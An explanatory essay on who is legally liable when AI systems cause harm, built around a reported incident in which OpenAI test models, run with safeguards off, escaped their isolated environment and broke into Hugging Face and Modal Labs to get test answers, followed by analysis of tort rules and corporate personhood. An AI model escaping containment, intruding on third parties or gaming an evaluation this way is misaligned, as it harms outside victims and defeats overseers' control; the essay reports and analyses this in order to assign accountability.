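# AI Companies as Dangerous Tools: Corporate Personhood and the Liability of Developers and Operators

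## The question, the parties and the basic rules of liability

Liability for AI is the set of legal rules that decide who must pay or face another sanction when an AI system causes harm. Judges and legislatures made most of these rules before computers existed, for carts, explosives, factories and employees, and lawyers now apply them to software that can work through a long task with little supervision. The strongest AI systems come from companies. A company is an unusual defendant because it can own property, sign contracts and owe damages, but acts only through the people who work for it and the machines they run. A dispute over harm from an AI system is therefore often also about companies and how far their managers and owners should answer for the result.

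### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company reported that an autonomous AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps toward a goal, had broken into part of its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release.

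OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. For these tests, it deliberately switched off the safeguards used in its public products and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the models off the internet. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and review a log of more than 17,000 events. At the time of its disclosure, it was still checking whether the intrusion had reached customer or partner data. A second technology company, Modal Labs, said that OpenAI's agent had also entered its systems, as Fortune (2026) confirmed.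 OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services.

OpenAI called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident". It said that it had shut the prototype down, was helping Hugging Face investigate and had tightened its internal controls, slowing research somewhat. On August 26 it published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The same day, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs, weeks earlier, that its models were escaping their test environments.

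Accounts differ on who noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The difference could matter in court because a judge or jury deciding whether OpenAI took enough care would look at how well it monitored its own test.

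### Who should answer

The model is the easiest candidate for liability to rule out. It owns nothing, so it cannot pay, and it is not a legal person, meaning a human or other entity that can hold rights and duties. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that a draft statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal body, starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can hold it liable.

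The usual answer is that the company is liable. Legal responsibility is likely to stay with the organizations that develop, deploy or control such systems, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), another law firm's briefing. Hugging Face has so far not tested this in court, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that it would not take legal action for the time being. He instead asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web reported the demands in *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

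California sued on November 16. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the operating business; the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it; and a hundred unnamed "Does", placeholders that let a plaintiff add defendants later. The complaint therefore reaches one level above the business, but it does not name any manager. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida had sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to consumers (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

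It is also possible that nobody should pay. In CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), Delangue compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people leave running unattended and which may still leak, and said that engineers sometimes make mistakes. If the mistake was excusable rather than careless, some of the rules described below would leave Hugging Face to bear its own loss. Delangue did not want that as a general result, and warned of constant cyberattacks if the companies that create agents are not accountable for them.

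### A dangerous system and a dangerous company

Debate about the case tends to confuse the claim that an AI system is a dangerous tool with the claim that the company offering it is one. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues along the lines of the first claim, borrowing the legal label "ultrahazardous", which courts have applied to activities such as blasting. Neither claim implies the other, since a laboratory can store a lethal virus safely for decades and a company can ruin thousands of people using only a spreadsheet.

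The two claims also lead to different defendants. If the AI system is the dangerous thing, the obvious defendant is its keeper, the one who has custody or control of it. Here that is OpenAI, and liability can stop with the company. If the company is the dangerous thing, it must have a keeper too, which leads to its executives, its directors and perhaps its dominant shareholders. That further step assumes that a company is an instrument people use, which conflicts with the view that a company is a person who answers for itself.

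The California case contains language of both kinds. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", which is a claim about the systems. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his position that OpenAI is itself a public nuisance, the legal term for something that interferes with the rights of the public at large, such as an obstruction across a highway. In the introduction to the complaint, however, the danger to the public is OpenAI's failure to secure and monitor its testing, which is a claim about conduct. A court could accept that claim without finding that the organization itself is a dangerous thing.

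### Developer, operator and user

Any case of this sort involves three roles. The developer trains an AI model or designs an AI system and makes it available. The operator, which many statutes call the "deployer", puts the system to work and controls how it is used. The user gives the system a task but has no control over how the system is built or run.

The developer, operator and user of an AI system are often different parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer to make room. The man was the user, and whoever trained the underlying model was the developer. A separate business may have built and run the agent, and a cloud provider may have hosted it, so each could blame the others.

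OpenAI has no such excuse in the Hugging Face case, because it filled all three roles. It trained the models, ran them on its own infrastructure with its own settings, and set the task. This makes the case simpler than most. According to the final version of the Taskforce's statement on English law, as summarized in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm that arises after others have taken up the model. The harm in the Hugging Face case came instead from OpenAI's own test.

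A company harmed by one AI system might also, as a host, be among those who have to answer for another. On July 30, two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress sent the company questions about tools on its site that people had used to make fake nude images. The letter asked Hugging Face to explain the roles of the host, the person running the tool, the developer of the underlying model and any outside service provider in preventing misuse.

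### The basic rules

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If a customer slips on a bakery's freshly mopped floor, the baker may have to pay if he put up no warning, but owes nothing if he did everything a sensible person would do. The duty of care does not depend on a contract. An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so Hugging Face would not need to have been OpenAI's customer for OpenAI to owe it that duty.

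Hugging Face would still face two difficulties. First, the duty is strongest for injury to people and physical property, but much of this loss was staff time, investigation and exposed data. Second, it would have to show that a careful company would have foreseen the escape. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but later defendants could not. If Sabin's report of earlier warnings is right, even OpenAI's claim to have been surprised looks weak.

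**Strict liability** means that the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. The standard example is a demolition firm that uses explosives. If the blast cracks a neighbor's wall, the firm pays even if it took excellent precautions. Some people want this rule for AI agents that escape control. The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves, so OpenAI itself would count as having hacked Hugging Face. According to Axios, Calo doubts that US courts would go that far under present law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

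**Product liability** makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm that the defect causes. If a new oven catches fire because of bad wiring, the manufacturer may owe damages to the owner and to a guest who is burned. A Lawfare article on the subject's history recounts that nineteenth-century courts mostly confined such claims to people who had a contract with the seller, until *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, broke down that limit. The rule doesn't fit Hugging Face's situation well, because OpenAI had not sold or released the prototype to anybody and had removed the protections from the other model for the test.

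**Vicarious liability** makes one party, usually an employer, pay for a wrong that another commits while acting for it. If a bakery's driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the bakery pays, even if its managers chose and trained the driver well. In a passage that eNCA reproduces, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Vicarious liability covers only wrongs connected to the job, so it might not apply to a worker who hacked another firm for private amusement. The models, however, broke in to complete the task that OpenAI had given them.

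**Limited liability** means that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares in the bakery can lose the $1,000, but if the bakery burns down the street and owes $1 million, creditors cannot collect the rest from that shareholder. The company itself still owes the full sum until its assets run out. Shareholders also remain liable for their own wrongdoing, so one who carelessly drives the delivery van into a cyclist is liable like any other driver.

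### Compensation, punishment and regulation

Holding someone responsible can mean making them compensate the victim or punishing them. Compensation is based on the victim's loss, which for Hugging Face would be the cost of investigation and rebuilding, plus any harm the exposed data led to. Punishment depends on the wrongdoer's blame, and a fine goes to the state whether or not the victim recovers anything. Whether the attack was a crime is a separate and harder question, since criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind.

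Regulation sets duties in advance, and a company can break them without hurting anyone. For example, within days of OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that tort law will largely govern AI development as long as advance regulation stays weak. Tort law is the part of private law that contains negligence and most of the other rules above.

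California wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, which resembles regulation by a judge. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state calls risky, and to restore money that people and organizations lost. Finally, it seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The Attorney General says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misleading statement to each customer could produce a far larger total. The penalties would not reimburse Hugging Face for its clean-up. Unless the court ordered OpenAI to restore those losses, Hugging Face would still have to bring its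 own claim.

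## The firm as a tool that people use

California's lawsuit against OpenAI names no manager. Whether managers and owners should also be held responsible depends partly on what a company is. On the tool view of the firm, a company is a tool made up of people, contracts and machines, and the people who direct it are responsible for what it does. This view combines ideas from business ethics, law, economics and computer science. It has no single author and is not a named legal doctrine, and some of the writers whose ideas it uses would reject its conclusion.

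### The argument

In steps, the tool view runs as follows:

1. A firm has no aims apart from those that its people and its rules give it.
2. A firm multiplies what its controlling persons can do. These are the people who can direct it, such as executives, directors and dominant shareholders.
3. Responsibility for what an instrument does belongs to the people who direct it.
4. Therefore, responsibility for what a firm does belongs to its controlling persons.

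The view that firms have no aims of their own owes most to Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist at Santa Clara University. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) argues that companies only ever have "as if" intentions, even though people often say that a company wants to enter a market or intended to mislead its customers. A thermostat similarly behaves as if it wanted the room to be warm. Velasquez also holds that individual members are always causally responsible for a corporate act, for example by signing the contract or giving the order.

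Part of a firm's reach comes from the law. Without a company, every investor in a business would need a separate relationship with every supplier, employee and customer. The economist Iwai (1999) points out in *Persons, Things and Corporations* that, for N investors and M outsiders, a company contracting in its own name reduces the number of relationships from N × M to N + M. With 100 investors and 1,000 outsiders, the number falls from 100,000 to 1,100. A firm that has no ends of its own and extends the reach of people who do looks very much like a tool.

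A reviewer of Laukyte's *The intelligent machine* (2021) remarked that nobody can hold a watermill liable for killing a fish. Bhargava and Velasquez make a similar point about companies in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019). They compare a company to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that the person can only do what the neuroscientist wants. Because a company acts only through its members and cannot reject what they put into it, it nearly always has an excuse when they are to blame for what it does.

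This does not fully support the conclusion that controlling persons answer for what the firm does. Velasquez blames the people who brought the act about, and they may be junior. If a salesman invents a fraud and hides it from his superiors, Velasquez would blame the salesman, but under the tool view as stated, the superiors would be responsible even though they did not direct the fraud. The conclusion should be that controlling persons answer only for what the firm does at their direction or because they failed to keep it under control.

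### A tool made of people

A firm is a composite tool, and it differs from a hammer in that some of its parts are people, who can refuse to work. An accountant, for example, can decline to sign false accounts.

This makes control less certain than it looks on an organization chart. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls how OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, but could not uphold the decision against an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors.

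Employees who can refuse an order may share responsibility for obeying it. The tool view therefore does not excuse an engineer who knowingly carries out a harmful instruction. Bhargava and Velasquez worry that blaming the company lets such people escape responsibility, while punishing it also hurts others, such as the cleaning staff, who had nothing to do with the wrong.

Replacing employees with software removes some of these chances to refuse. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a loan-approval program written by a racist programmer. The program goes on discriminating even if the programmer has a change of heart, whereas if everyone in a racist organization has a change of heart, they will start to get rid of its racist policies. Developers train AI models to decline some harmful tasks, but the company controls that training, and OpenAI switched off its safeguards for the tests that led to the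 Hugging Face attack. When fewer people stand between an order and its effects, more of the responsibility rests with whoever gave the order.

### Machine, thing or creature

In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen described the corporation in a way that comes close to the tool view. His book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* called it "a machine endowed with artificial intelligence" (quoted in Iwai). Reyes (2021) recounts Dan-Cohen's story of an entrepreneur named Rupert Personless, who sets up a corporation with several partners to make small widgets. The company hires employees, operates several factories, goes public and gains more and more shareholders. By then no one person matters much to it. The founder's surname suggests that the company could do without people altogether.

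Seeing a company as a tool affects which rights it can claim. Laukyte argues that calling companies persons has helped them gain rights meant for human beings, and would use "intelligent machine" for both companies and AI systems. On Dan-Cohen's account, as Laukyte reports it, a company can claim rights that serve social welfare, but generally not out of respect for its own autonomy. People reason about other tools in the same way. They let a fire engine run a red light for the sake of the people it is going to help, not out of respect for the engine. The word "intelligent" fits the tool view less well, because an intelligent machine may choose its own steps, and people direct it less as it chooses more of them.

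Iwai thinks the argument over whether a company is a person has lasted so long because a company is both a person and a thing. A shareholder who takes a gadget from the company's factory is stealing, because the company owns the gadget and the shareholder owns only a piece of the company. Ownership therefore has two layers: the shareholders own the company as a thing, and the company, as a legal person, owns the factory. A grocer who has not incorporated, by contrast, owns the shop's apples directly.

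How far a company resembles a tool depends on who owns it. According to Iwai, someone who holds more than half the shares can direct the company's managers at will, or even dissolve it and sell what it owns. The company is still a legal person, but in practice it is its owner's thing. Iwai also argues that because one company can own another, the law allows a company that no outsider controls. He places American companies closer to the owner's thing and Japanese companies closer to the independent person.

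In a later talk, *The Moral Responsibility of Business Corporations and Fiduciary Individuals* (2013), Iwai compared the company to a puppet in Japanese bunraku theater and its managers to the puppeteers, but he held the company responsible too. The company itself signs contracts with outsiders and owes them damages, so it must answer to them. Its managers must also answer because they are its fiduciaries, which means they have to act loyally and carefully on its behalf. The same applies to a controlling shareholder who has taken on that role. Iwai would cap managers' liability at the income and other benefits they gained from the job. His conclusion is milder than the tool view's and probably better for victims, since a company usually has more money than its managers.

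In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) moves further from the tool view and counts a large company as an intelligent agent, made of people somewhat as a person is made of cells. A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A large company fits this definition because it gathers information, stores it in documents and in its employees' heads, and makes plans to reach its goals. Kuipers stops short of calling it a person, because it probably cannot feel shame or guilt and so has no conscience.

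The tool view fails at its first step if a company has goals of its own. Kuipers's main example of a goal is increasing shareholder value, but a company gets that goal from its legal form and its board, and the tool view allows aims to come from rules and people. Kuipers also shows that US law lets directors consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interest. So when a company puts immediate profit above everything else, it is partly because the people in charge chose to.

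### The comparison with superintelligence

In 2012 Kuipers saw very little risk from misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI systems that are far more capable than any human at nearly everything and whose goals conflict with people's own. He thought people were overlooking corporations, which are artificial agents that already exist, pursue wealth and are driven to survive. He feared subjugation more than extinction, and pointed out that chickens and dairy cows do not face extinction either. Tucker (2023), in *Applying Torts to Juridical Persons*, likewise calls corporations "the first artificial intelligences", with people and procedures in place of silicon.

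Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on an AI alignment website, compares companies with superintelligences one ability at a time. Companies far outdo individuals at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Companies gain much less when one person has to do the thinking. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its best player of the board game Go, but it would not have played far above that person's level. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team from the rest of the world. A company also cannot think faster than the people in it.

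The article also finds that companies and misaligned superintelligences differ in motive. The usual example of a misaligned superintelligence is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn everything, including people, into them. The people in a company have many goals, and these can conflict. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal liability, and even a tobacco company's staff might resist a plan that would kill them. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the people who took the greatest legal risk would not receive all of the benefit.

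These points favor the tool view because they make a company's conduct depend on what its people are willing to do and on what could happen to them personally. They also assume that the company consists of human beings. A company that hands research and decisions to AI systems is less limited by human speed and scruples. Arbital adds that companies can do little to improve their basic intelligence because they cannot redesign their staff. AI companies may be an exception. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

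Even a good comparison between companies and superintelligence would not settle which danger is greater. Arbital rejects the inference that superintelligence must be as manageable as companies have been. It also rejects the claim that companies are "the real danger" when its proponents have not first shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely.

### Harm that nobody chose

Companies sometimes do things that nobody in them chose. Suppose that one team at an AI company tests a model without internet access, another team later connects it to a booking service, and a third approves the release after checking that both teams followed their instructions. The model then causes damage that only someone who knew all of these details could have predicted. Nobody who controls the company directed this, and perhaps nobody was careless.

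The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote at length, says such cases leave a shortfall in responsibility. Individuals may be "blamelessly ignorant" of how their contributions affect what the company does. Pettit would hold the company itself responsible, relying on a theory of group agency under which an organized group can have its own intentions. Otherwise, he warns, people could use companies to do harm without any of them being fully answerable for it.

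Bhargava and Velasquez reply that sometimes nobody is to blame for a bad outcome, since outcomes don't come with a fixed amount of responsibility that someone must bear. But people who set up a company as a shield for wrongdoing are to blame for doing so. Bhargava and Velasquez also think that Pettit's approach makes it too easy to find a company guilty. Suppose that BP spills oil and everyone blames the company because no individual seems to be at fault. Investigators then discover that a foreign government's mole caused the spill. BP was clearly not to blame, yet the only thing that has changed is what people know about one individual.

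Velasquez had earlier argued that the case for a separate corporate agent rests on a mistake about wholes and parts, derived from the fallacy of division, which is the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of each part. If eight people row a boat across a lake, none of them rowed it across alone, but it does not follow that a ninth rower did.

These replies are more convincing about blame than about compensation. Whoever was harmed by the badly connected model still bears the loss, even if nobody was at fault. A defender of the tool view could say that people who use a powerful instrument should pay for the harm it does even if they were careful, as the demolition firm does under strict liability. But that is a claim about who should bear the cost, and it may apply to the company more than to the people who run it.

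For example, Tucker says the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 moved the cost of charges on stolen cards from customers to merchants and banks, which gave them a reason to build automatic fraud detection. Customers can get their money back without anyone catching the thief or finding a careless bank manager. Tucker suggests that AI needs similar rules because AI systems can make it cheaper to injure people without making trials cheaper.

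Pettit also argues that the company should be held responsible because shareholders will then have a reason to keep a check on the board. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that this may work, but they side with the business ethicist John Hasnas, who calls it unjust to punish a whole group for what some of its members did. That objection is strong against punishment but weaker against compensation, which does not have to imply that every shareholder or employee did wrong.

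### Companies that nobody controls

A large firm may also have nobody who directs the whole. Kuipers notes that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which he argues would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. A tiny company is practically indistinguishable from the people who created it, but in a large one even the chief executive keeps the job only while seeming to serve the company's goals, and other parts of the organization can block attempts to change those goals.

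The Apple case proves less than Kuipers thinks. He grants that the firing could be seen as a political struggle among senior managers, and the winners of such a struggle go on to direct the company. The tool view requires that people control the company, so it still holds if one of them is replaceable.

The tool view offers little guidance in the harder case where hundreds of managers each control a little, the shareholders are scattered, and the board approves whatever executives propose. Responsibility may then divide into portions too small to matter. Good records help, and Tucker points out that companies run on internal messages, which can show who knew what. At Wells Fargo, where staff had opened accounts without customers' consent, investigators found messages showing that executives knew. The bank still paid the $3 billion settlement, so identifying the people in charge did not by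 itself make them pay.

In many technology companies, the controlling persons are easy to identify. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Founders commonly use this arrangement to raise money from public investors without losing their voting majority.

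### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with five classes of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing divides power as follows:

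| Holder | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | Generally elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| The seven co-founders' company (one Class F share) | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, including the election of the other directors | None from this share |
| Public shareholders and other holders of Class A | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
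| Employees other than the co-founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters only | None from this class |
| Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google (Class N) | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg reported in October that four of its five seats were filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman. The co-founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, those votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose their special share after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining in their joint company.

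Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which appears to pass Iwai's test for turning a company into its owner's thing. But Iwai's majority shareholder dominates the managers by winning every vote at a shareholders' meeting, and the founders can't do that because the trust chooses most of the board. They can win most other shareholder votes, and two of them hold the top executive posts, but the trust can replace most of the directors who supervise those executives. Mowshowitz still expects the founders largely to run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If enough founders leave, he expects the trust to run it.

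Suppose Anthropic's chief executive ordered the release of a system despite clear warnings, and the system then caused serious harm. On the tool view, the chief executive and anyone else who gave or approved the order would be responsible first. Directors who knew of the warnings and allowed the release would share responsibility, because they could have stopped it. The trustees choose directors but do not run the company, so they would be responsible for choosing badly, or for leaving directors in place after learning what was happening. Co-founders who had no part in the release would be responsible only for how they used their joint vote, and an engineer who hid the warnings would be responsible for hiding them. Whether a court could make any of these people pay is a separate legal question.

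Public shareholders would not be responsible. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, so they don't direct the firm, although their shares would probably lose value if Anthropic had to pay damages. Pettit's hope that shareholders will restrain the board is also weak here, because they cannot outvote the founders. Amazon and Google have even less voting power through their Class N shares. As business partners, they may still have influence through their contracts, and if either used it to force the release, that company would also be responsible under the tool view.

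No one can tell from the filing who would win a serious conflict. Directors chosen by the trust might dismiss a chief executive, and the staff might refuse to accept it, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. If their refusal reversed the decision, the employees would have exercised real control over the company, and on the tool view they would bear some responsibility for what the reinstated chief executive did next.

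## The firm as a legal person, and companies run by AI

On the tool view, the people who control Anthropic are responsible for what it does. But in law, Anthropic owns its computers, owes its debts, and appears in court under its own name. The rival view builds on this fact. In its weak version, a company has rights and duties of its own, and in a stronger version, it is an agent that can do wrong and deserve blame. Companies run by AI systems are a useful test of both views because they may have no human manager to sue or punish.

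### What legal personhood does

Suppose a bakery company signs a five-year lease and its founder sells her shares after one year. The company is still the tenant and still owes the rent, so the landlord does not have to find out who owns the shares now. If the rent stops, the landlord sues the company and collects from its bank account. This is possible because the company is a legal person. It owns property, makes contracts and goes to court in its own name, even when the people in it change.

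The modern form of corporate personhood dates to 1602, when the Dutch East India Company became a legal person, according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from advanced technology. Legal persons don't have to be groups of people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) mentions temples in India, the Whanganui River in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. A river cannot instruct a lawyer, so human guardians act for it.

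Personhood is also separate from limited liability, although most companies have both. In most US states, a general partnership is a legal entity distinct from its partners, but the partners are still liable for its debts if it cannot pay them. A legislature can therefore let a business own property, sue and be sued without shielding the people behind it from its debts.

### Dewey and the word "person"

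Lawyers have long disagreed about what a corporation is, and Chesterman describes several theories. On the aggregate theory, a corporation is a group of people who have agreed to act as one, and "person" is shorthand for their contracts. On the fiction and concession theories, it is a creation of the state and exists only because the law recognizes it. Realists think a corporation becomes an entity in its own right, with interests that may differ from its members' interests. Chesterman finds realism more popular among theorists than among judges and legislators.

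The American philosopher John Dewey thought that courts did not need to choose. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, quotes the main passage of Dewey's 1926 article, *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026). Dewey suggested that "person" could simply mean "a right-and-duty-bearing unit". Calling something a person would then imply only that it has whatever rights and duties the courts find it to have. Dewey compared this with calling a wine dry. Nobody objects that the wine is a liquid, because "dry" has its own meaning for drinks.

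Dewey also observed that courts had managed without an agreed theory of personality, and that theory had sometimes made particular claims harder to settle. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, the judge would decide whether OpenAI owed it a duty and breached that duty, without considering whether OpenAI has a mind. But Dewey's definition describes only the rights and duties a unit already has, so a legislature deciding which ones to give a new kind of company needs another argument.

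Orts builds on Dewey by separating people from persons. People are human beings, a natural kind, while persons are entities to which the law gives rights and often, but not always, duties. The two groups overlap only partly. A university is a person but not one of the people, and for centuries the law treated enslaved people as property. Orts thinks lawyers who forget the difference make real mistakes, and gives the example of *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the US Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to corporate spending on elections. A company may need the right to own a factory to run one, but it doesn't follow that it needs the political rights of a citizen.

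### Why the tool view can accept this

In this thin sense, personhood is compatible with the tool view. The Whanganui River's guardians can sue a polluter on its behalf without anyone believing that the river has intentions. A company's personhood may likewise be a useful feature of the tool, since it lets investors pool their money and lets an injured customer sue one defendant instead of a thousand shareholders.

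The conflict begins when someone uses the company's liability to excuse the people behind it, which Dewey's definition does not support. If a bakery's director orders the staff to disconnect a fire alarm, the company and the director may both owe damages to people hurt in a fire, because two legal persons can have duties concerning the same event. The company's legal personhood is not enough to show that it should be liable instead of its director.

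### The firm as an agent

The philosopher Peter French made a much stronger claim in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that every company has an internal decision structure, which consists of an organization chart and rules for recognizing which decisions are the company's. On this view, an engineer's wish to release an AI model is only the engineer's own, but if the safety team approves the release and the board votes for it under the company's procedures, the company has decided to release the model.

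The company's reasons may also differ from those of its directors. The minutes may record that the board approved the release because it fitted the company's strategy, when one director voted to please the chair and another hoped to sell her shares at a higher price. French concluded that the company acts on reasons of its own, and so has intentions and is a full member of the moral community. But the example shows only that people can set up rules under which a decision has an official reason. Velasquez would call the result an "as if" intention, and the tool view already allows a firm's aims to come from its rules.

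Christian List and Philip Pettit have a more precise argument in *Group Agency* (2011). It relies on a problem with majority voting that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Consider an AI company with a three-member release committee. Its policy is to release a model if staff have tested all the required safeguards and the model has passed the tests they ran, and otherwise to hold it back. The members disagree about the facts:

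| Member | Safeguards tested? | Tests passed? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each member's opinions are consistent, but the majority's opinions contradict each other. If the committee votes directly on release, it holds the model back. If it votes on the two factual questions and then applies its policy, it releases a model that only Asha thinks is ready. If each member were equally likely to hold any of the four possible pairs of opinions, independently of the others, this conflict would arise in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9% of the time. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can answer every question and always avoid such contradictions.

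Companies usually face these questions one at a time. Suppose that in March the committee tells a regulator that staff have tested all the safeguards, and in April it tells customers that the model has passed. In May it has to decide on release. It can follow the majority of its members and contradict its earlier statements, or it can stand by those statements and release the model against the wishes of most members. Outsiders cannot rely on a company that keeps contradicting itself, so a well-organized company will develop ways to keep its judgments consistent. Its judgment on a question may then differ from that of most of its members. List and Pettit think that a group can in this sense have a mind of its own, although it consists only of its members and the way they are organized.

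They would hold such a group responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand what is at stake, and has enough control to choose either way. Many large companies probably meet these conditions.

The voting paradox damages the tool view less than it may seem to. The members' opinions and the voting rule determine the outcome, and people chose the rule. Ben and Carla can also see where the vote is heading. If all three members know that two of them oppose the release, and nobody asks the committee to reconsider, they share the blame for what follows. A company that splits the questions among separate teams is a harder case, because perhaps nobody there knows that most of the people involved would have opposed the release. A defender of the tool view can blame whoever designed the process, but that person may have left years ago, or may have chosen a sensible design that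 failed once.

### The two views compared

The tool view and the agency view give different answers when a company causes serious harm:

| Question | The firm is a tool | The firm is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company, and any controlling persons who directed the harm or failed to keep the company under control | The company, and any individuals who committed a wrong of their own |
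| Who is punished? | Only the people at fault | The company, and any people at fault |
| What rights follow? | Those that are useful to human beings, such as owning property | Perhaps some for the company's own sake, though supporters disagree |
| Which remedies fit? | Damages from managers, removing or disqualifying them, selling or breaking up the company | Fines on the company, court-ordered changes to how it makes decisions, dissolution |

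The views differ more about punishment than about compensation. Under the tool view, a victim can still collect first from the company, which has the money, and then recover the rest from its managers if they were at fault. But a fine meant to express blame makes little sense if the company is only an instrument. A fine can still take away profits or give shareholders a reason to choose better directors.

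Agency doesn't determine what rights a company should have. French thought corporations should have the rights and privileges that moral persons normally have. List and Pettit would give groups only those rights that serve the interests of individual human beings, so their view is closer to Dan-Cohen's than to French's.

The lawsuits against OpenAI seek remedies of both kinds. California's request for an order changing how OpenAI works suits the agency view because it targets the company's procedures, though a supporter of the tool view could see the order as repairing a dangerous machine. Florida's decision to sue Sam Altman alongside OpenAI fits the tool view better.

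### The algorithmic corporation

So far the company has contained people, and either view can hold them responsible for something. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own but AI systems run.

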